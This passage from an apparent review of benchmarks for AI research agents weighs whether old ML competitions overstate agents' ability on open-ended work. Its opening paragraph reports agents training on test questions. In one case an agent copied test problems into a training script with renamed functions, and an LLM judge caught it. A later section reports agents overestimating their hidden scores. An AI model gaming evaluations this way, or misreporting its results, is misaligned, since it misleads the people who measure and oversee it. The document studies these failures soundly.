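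An agent that can choose its own training data can also train on the test questions. An LLM judge checked the runs for this, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. It found 23 cases of contamination among the agents that Rank and colleagues tested in a later round. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs. In one flagged run, it copied test problems into its training script and added a suffix to the function names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on BFCL's test data too, apparently because the public dataset labels it "train". The 89% result presumably comes from a run that passed the check, but the judge can make mistakes.

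An engineer with a new taxi dataset faces a similar risk. If the agent may collect extra data, it might find a file that includes the rides held back for testing. On MLE-bench, the organisers have to keep the test labels out of the agent's files, but in open-ended work the agent has to help by recognising and excluding test data itself.

### How much a known method helps

If much of agents' success on old competitions comes from recovering existing answers, they should do far better when they have a good method to copy. They can on Kaggle tasks, as the insights of Jin and colleagues showed, but the effect has been smaller on research tasks.

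*NatureBench* gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original paper for each of the 90 tasks and told it to reproduce the method. It came within 5% of the published result, or did better, on 30 tasks. Without the paper, it succeeded on 33 tasks under a stricter standard, which required matching or beating the published result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 21 tasks with the paper and 24 without it, under the same two standards. The comparison is not quite fair, because an agent that must follow a paper cannot switch to an easier method. But knowing the published method clearly did not make these tasks easy. *NatureBench* attributes the remaining failures to the limited computing budget and the agents' abilities.

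Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from top contestants and research papers, and its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5. Its machine unlearning score rose from −18.0 to 6.8, but its rainfall score fell from 47.5 to 12.3. The test used one old model and seven tasks, so these differences could easily be chance. Lyu and colleagues gave agents web search, detailed explanations from the papers behind the existing methods, and background from textbooks. The gains were mostly modest, and agents could get as much from another round of ordinary revision.

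The difference is probably because winning Kaggle solutions often combine techniques that a language model can already code, so advice about which to use is enough, whereas a new scientific method may take days to implement and tune. If so, a recoverable answer would help most on ordinary competitions, which are the kind MLE-bench uses.

### CoMind in live competitions

A competition that is still running has no winning solution for an agent to recover, but it still provides the other help that a past competition does. *CoMind* reports that its agent, which builds on public notebooks and discussions, beat an average of 92.6% of human entrants across eight ongoing competitions.

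| Competition | Rank | Teams | Top | Medal under MLE-bench's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground, September 2025 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% | Bronze |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% | Silver |
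| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | 13.2% | Silver |

Each of these ranks would earn a medal on MLE-bench, where CoMind's medal rate was only 36.0%. If old competitions were easy mainly because their answers were public, CoMind should have done better on MLE-bench than in these competitions.

The two sets of competitions also differ in other ways. CoMind's developers chose the eight ongoing competitions, two of which had fewer than 70 teams. Playground competitions may attract fewer experts. The developers also restricted CoMind's access to shared data and models on MLE-bench. Because the eight competitions were still in progress when the ranks were recorded, other teams could still overtake the agent. Submitting the best public notebook unchanged would also beat many entrants, so the notebooks' writers deserve part of the credit.

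Even so, this is the most direct evidence against a strong form of the third premise. CoMind could not have copied a winner's write-up, and it competed with people who had the same tools and were scored on the same test rows. Its result shows that success in one competition can carry over to a new one. But the organisers had chosen the problem, data and metric, so the result is much weaker evidence about work where these are not given.

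### Choosing which experiments to run

The supports that remain in a live competition, such as a ready-made way to test each idea, may matter more than the missing answer. Lyu and colleagues removed part of this testing support in five tasks on training language models. Normally, an agent could test its method three times on a model with 345 million parameters. In the changed version, it could use the computing power of the first two tests for up to 20 smaller experiments, choosing the amount of text and the size of each model, from 51 million parameters upwards.

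Four of the five models did worse with this freedom, though a good researcher might use it to reject bad ideas before spending much computing power on them. GPT-5.4, the only model to improve, used little of the budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse. Five tasks is a small sample, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because the models and problems stayed the same and the total computing power stayed roughly the same.

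*OWE-Bench*, from November 2026, covers the similar problem of deciding when a piece of engineering is ready. Its 26 tasks include designing an electric aircraft, speeding up database software and teaching a language model chess tactics. The agent gets a starting solution and some example cases, but the score depends on hidden cases with other conditions that an engineer would expect the finished work to handle. For the aircraft, these are 34 simulated flights with different missions, winds and manufacturing variations.

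On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones. When asked to predict their hidden scores, the agents overestimated them by 21 points on average. The drop in scores resembles the selection gap on MLE-bench, but it also arises because the hidden cases can differ in kind from the provided ones, so the agent has to work out what else to test. A taxi company would have the same problem if its agent tuned a fare model on ordinary weekdays without being told that the model must also handle airport strikes.

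### Newer models and longer time limits

*OWE-Bench* is also the only one of these benchmarks with published scores for the leading models of late 2026. The table lists the best result from each study. All six tests have a fixed problem and a fixed metric.

| Test | What the agent has to work out | Best agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLRC-Bench, April 2025 | A method beyond the standard ones | Gemini, December 2024 version | 9.3% of the gap to the top human |
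| PostTrainBench, March 2026 | Training data and method | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2%, against 51.1% for official models |
| MLS-Bench, May 2026 | A component that works in several settings | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0, against 42.6 for existing methods |
| NatureBench, June 2026 | A method for a scientific dataset | Claude Opus 4.7 | Published result matched on 47.8% of tasks |
| ReX-MLE, July 2026 | A full process for medical images | Not separated here | Most submissions in the 0th percentile |
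| OWE-Bench, November 2026 | Which conditions to test and when to stop | Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% of the way from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling |

The earlier rows are weak evidence of what agents can do now. On PostTrainBench, the best Claude score rose from 9.9% to 23.2% between models released about six months apart. On OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 54.6%. GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2%. Some of Fable 5.2's lead may come from how the benchmark's developers chose the tasks. They rejected any task on which a leading agent already did well, and the four models they used for this included Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra but not Fable 5.2.

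Only 26 of the about 400 proposed tasks that passed the automatic checks made it into the benchmark, and this selection lowers every score. The developers say the results do not represent typical engineering work, where agents would presumably do better. The ceilings are exact answers for some tasks and estimates for others, so a score of 54.6% does not mean that the agent did half of what an engineer could do.

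Time limits can also hide ability. On OWE-Bench, six models ran with limits from 1/128 of the normal time up to the full 4 to 18 hours, and every model scored higher with more time. GPT models led when time was short, but Fable 5.2 led at the full limit. On NatureBench, agents had four hours to match work that probably took the original researchers months. On PostTrainBench, agents had ten GPU-hours, while the official models can take thousands to train.

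More time does not always help. In PostTrainBench, most agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved little after the first five hours. Lyu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro many more attempts at a few tasks. Its scores on the simpler tasks rose but soon levelled off, and on a harder deep-learning task they stayed below the best existing method. Time limits therefore explain only part of the gap between agents and published work, though probably a larger part for newer models, which can use longer sessions.

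### Work without a fixed metric

None of the six tests lets the agent decide what question to ask or how to judge the answer. Some research agents decide both when they propose an idea, run the experiments and write a paper, but there is no leaderboard to compare their results with.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 working systems, most of them built for research in computing and AI. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Nine systems chose their next experiments based on their own results. Only one of these had its findings externally validated during that process, and it predates LLM agents. The sample is small, and the reviewers agreed less on how autonomous a system was than on what its developers had released.

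Developers often have a language model grade the ideas instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their seven competitions and found that the ideas an LLM rated as innovative were not reliably the ones that worked. Open-ended work does not yet have a good score to compare with medal rates, so nobody can say by how many points a medal rate overstates an agent's ability to do it.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the third premise. Agents did worse when they had to plan their own experiments, and they overestimated their work when the test conditions were incomplete. This suggests that a clear target and a dependable way to test ideas matter more to success on competitions than a public winning solution does. Most of that success probably doesn't depend on a public winning solution, at least for recent agents.

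### Does the overstatement depend on the type of agent?

Moving from past competitions to open-ended work should hurt a search-based agent's performance most on tasks for which nobody has published anything useful, and a learning-based agent's most on tasks unlike the ones it practised on. Both are inferences from how the agents work. No published experiment seems to have compared how much the two kinds of agent drop in performance between old competitions and open-ended tasks.

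Such an experiment would measure what retrieval or training adds in each place. If $G_{\text{comp}}$ is the gain on old competitions and $G_{\text{open}}$ the gain on new, less structured tasks, both on the same scale, the competitions overstate the benefit by

$$G_{\text{comp}} - G_{\text{open}}$$

Suppose retrieval adds 15 points on competitions and 5 on new tasks, while training adds 20 points on competitions and 15 on new tasks. Competition scores would then overstate the value of retrieval on new tasks by 10 points and of training by 5. These figures are hypothetical, and competitions could just as well overstate training more than retrieval.

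The evidence on retrieval is mixed. Web search helped only a little on MLS-Bench, but that benchmark already supplies the best known methods, so there was less left to find. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, advice drawn from forecasting sales and COVID-19 cases greatly improved a forecast of electricity use. An agent can therefore benefit from reading about other problems with the same pitfalls, even when no one has solved its own.

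Lyu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on its own experiments in two tasks, updating its weights as it worked, but let it see scores from only two of the three settings. Its scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while those on the hidden setting fell. OpenEvolve, a program-evolution method that doesn't change the model's weights, had the same problem. The cause seems to be optimising for too few settings, whether the agent stores the result in its weights or in its code.

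That experiment trained on one task at a time, as Yang and colleagues did on Kaggle. Training across many tasks has done better. MLExpert, which was trained this way, also improved on tests outside Kaggle, although its training included similar scientific tasks.

Either agent probably loses less when the new work is closer to something it has already met. Given a new table of taxi fares, a search-based agent could read about bicycle hire, and a trained agent could rely on its practice with other tables. If the company instead wanted to find damaged roads from the vibration of its taxis, the search-based agent might still find a useful paper on vibration in machines. The trained agent might start with a method suited to tables of customers and have to discover by experiment that it doesn't suit vibration data.
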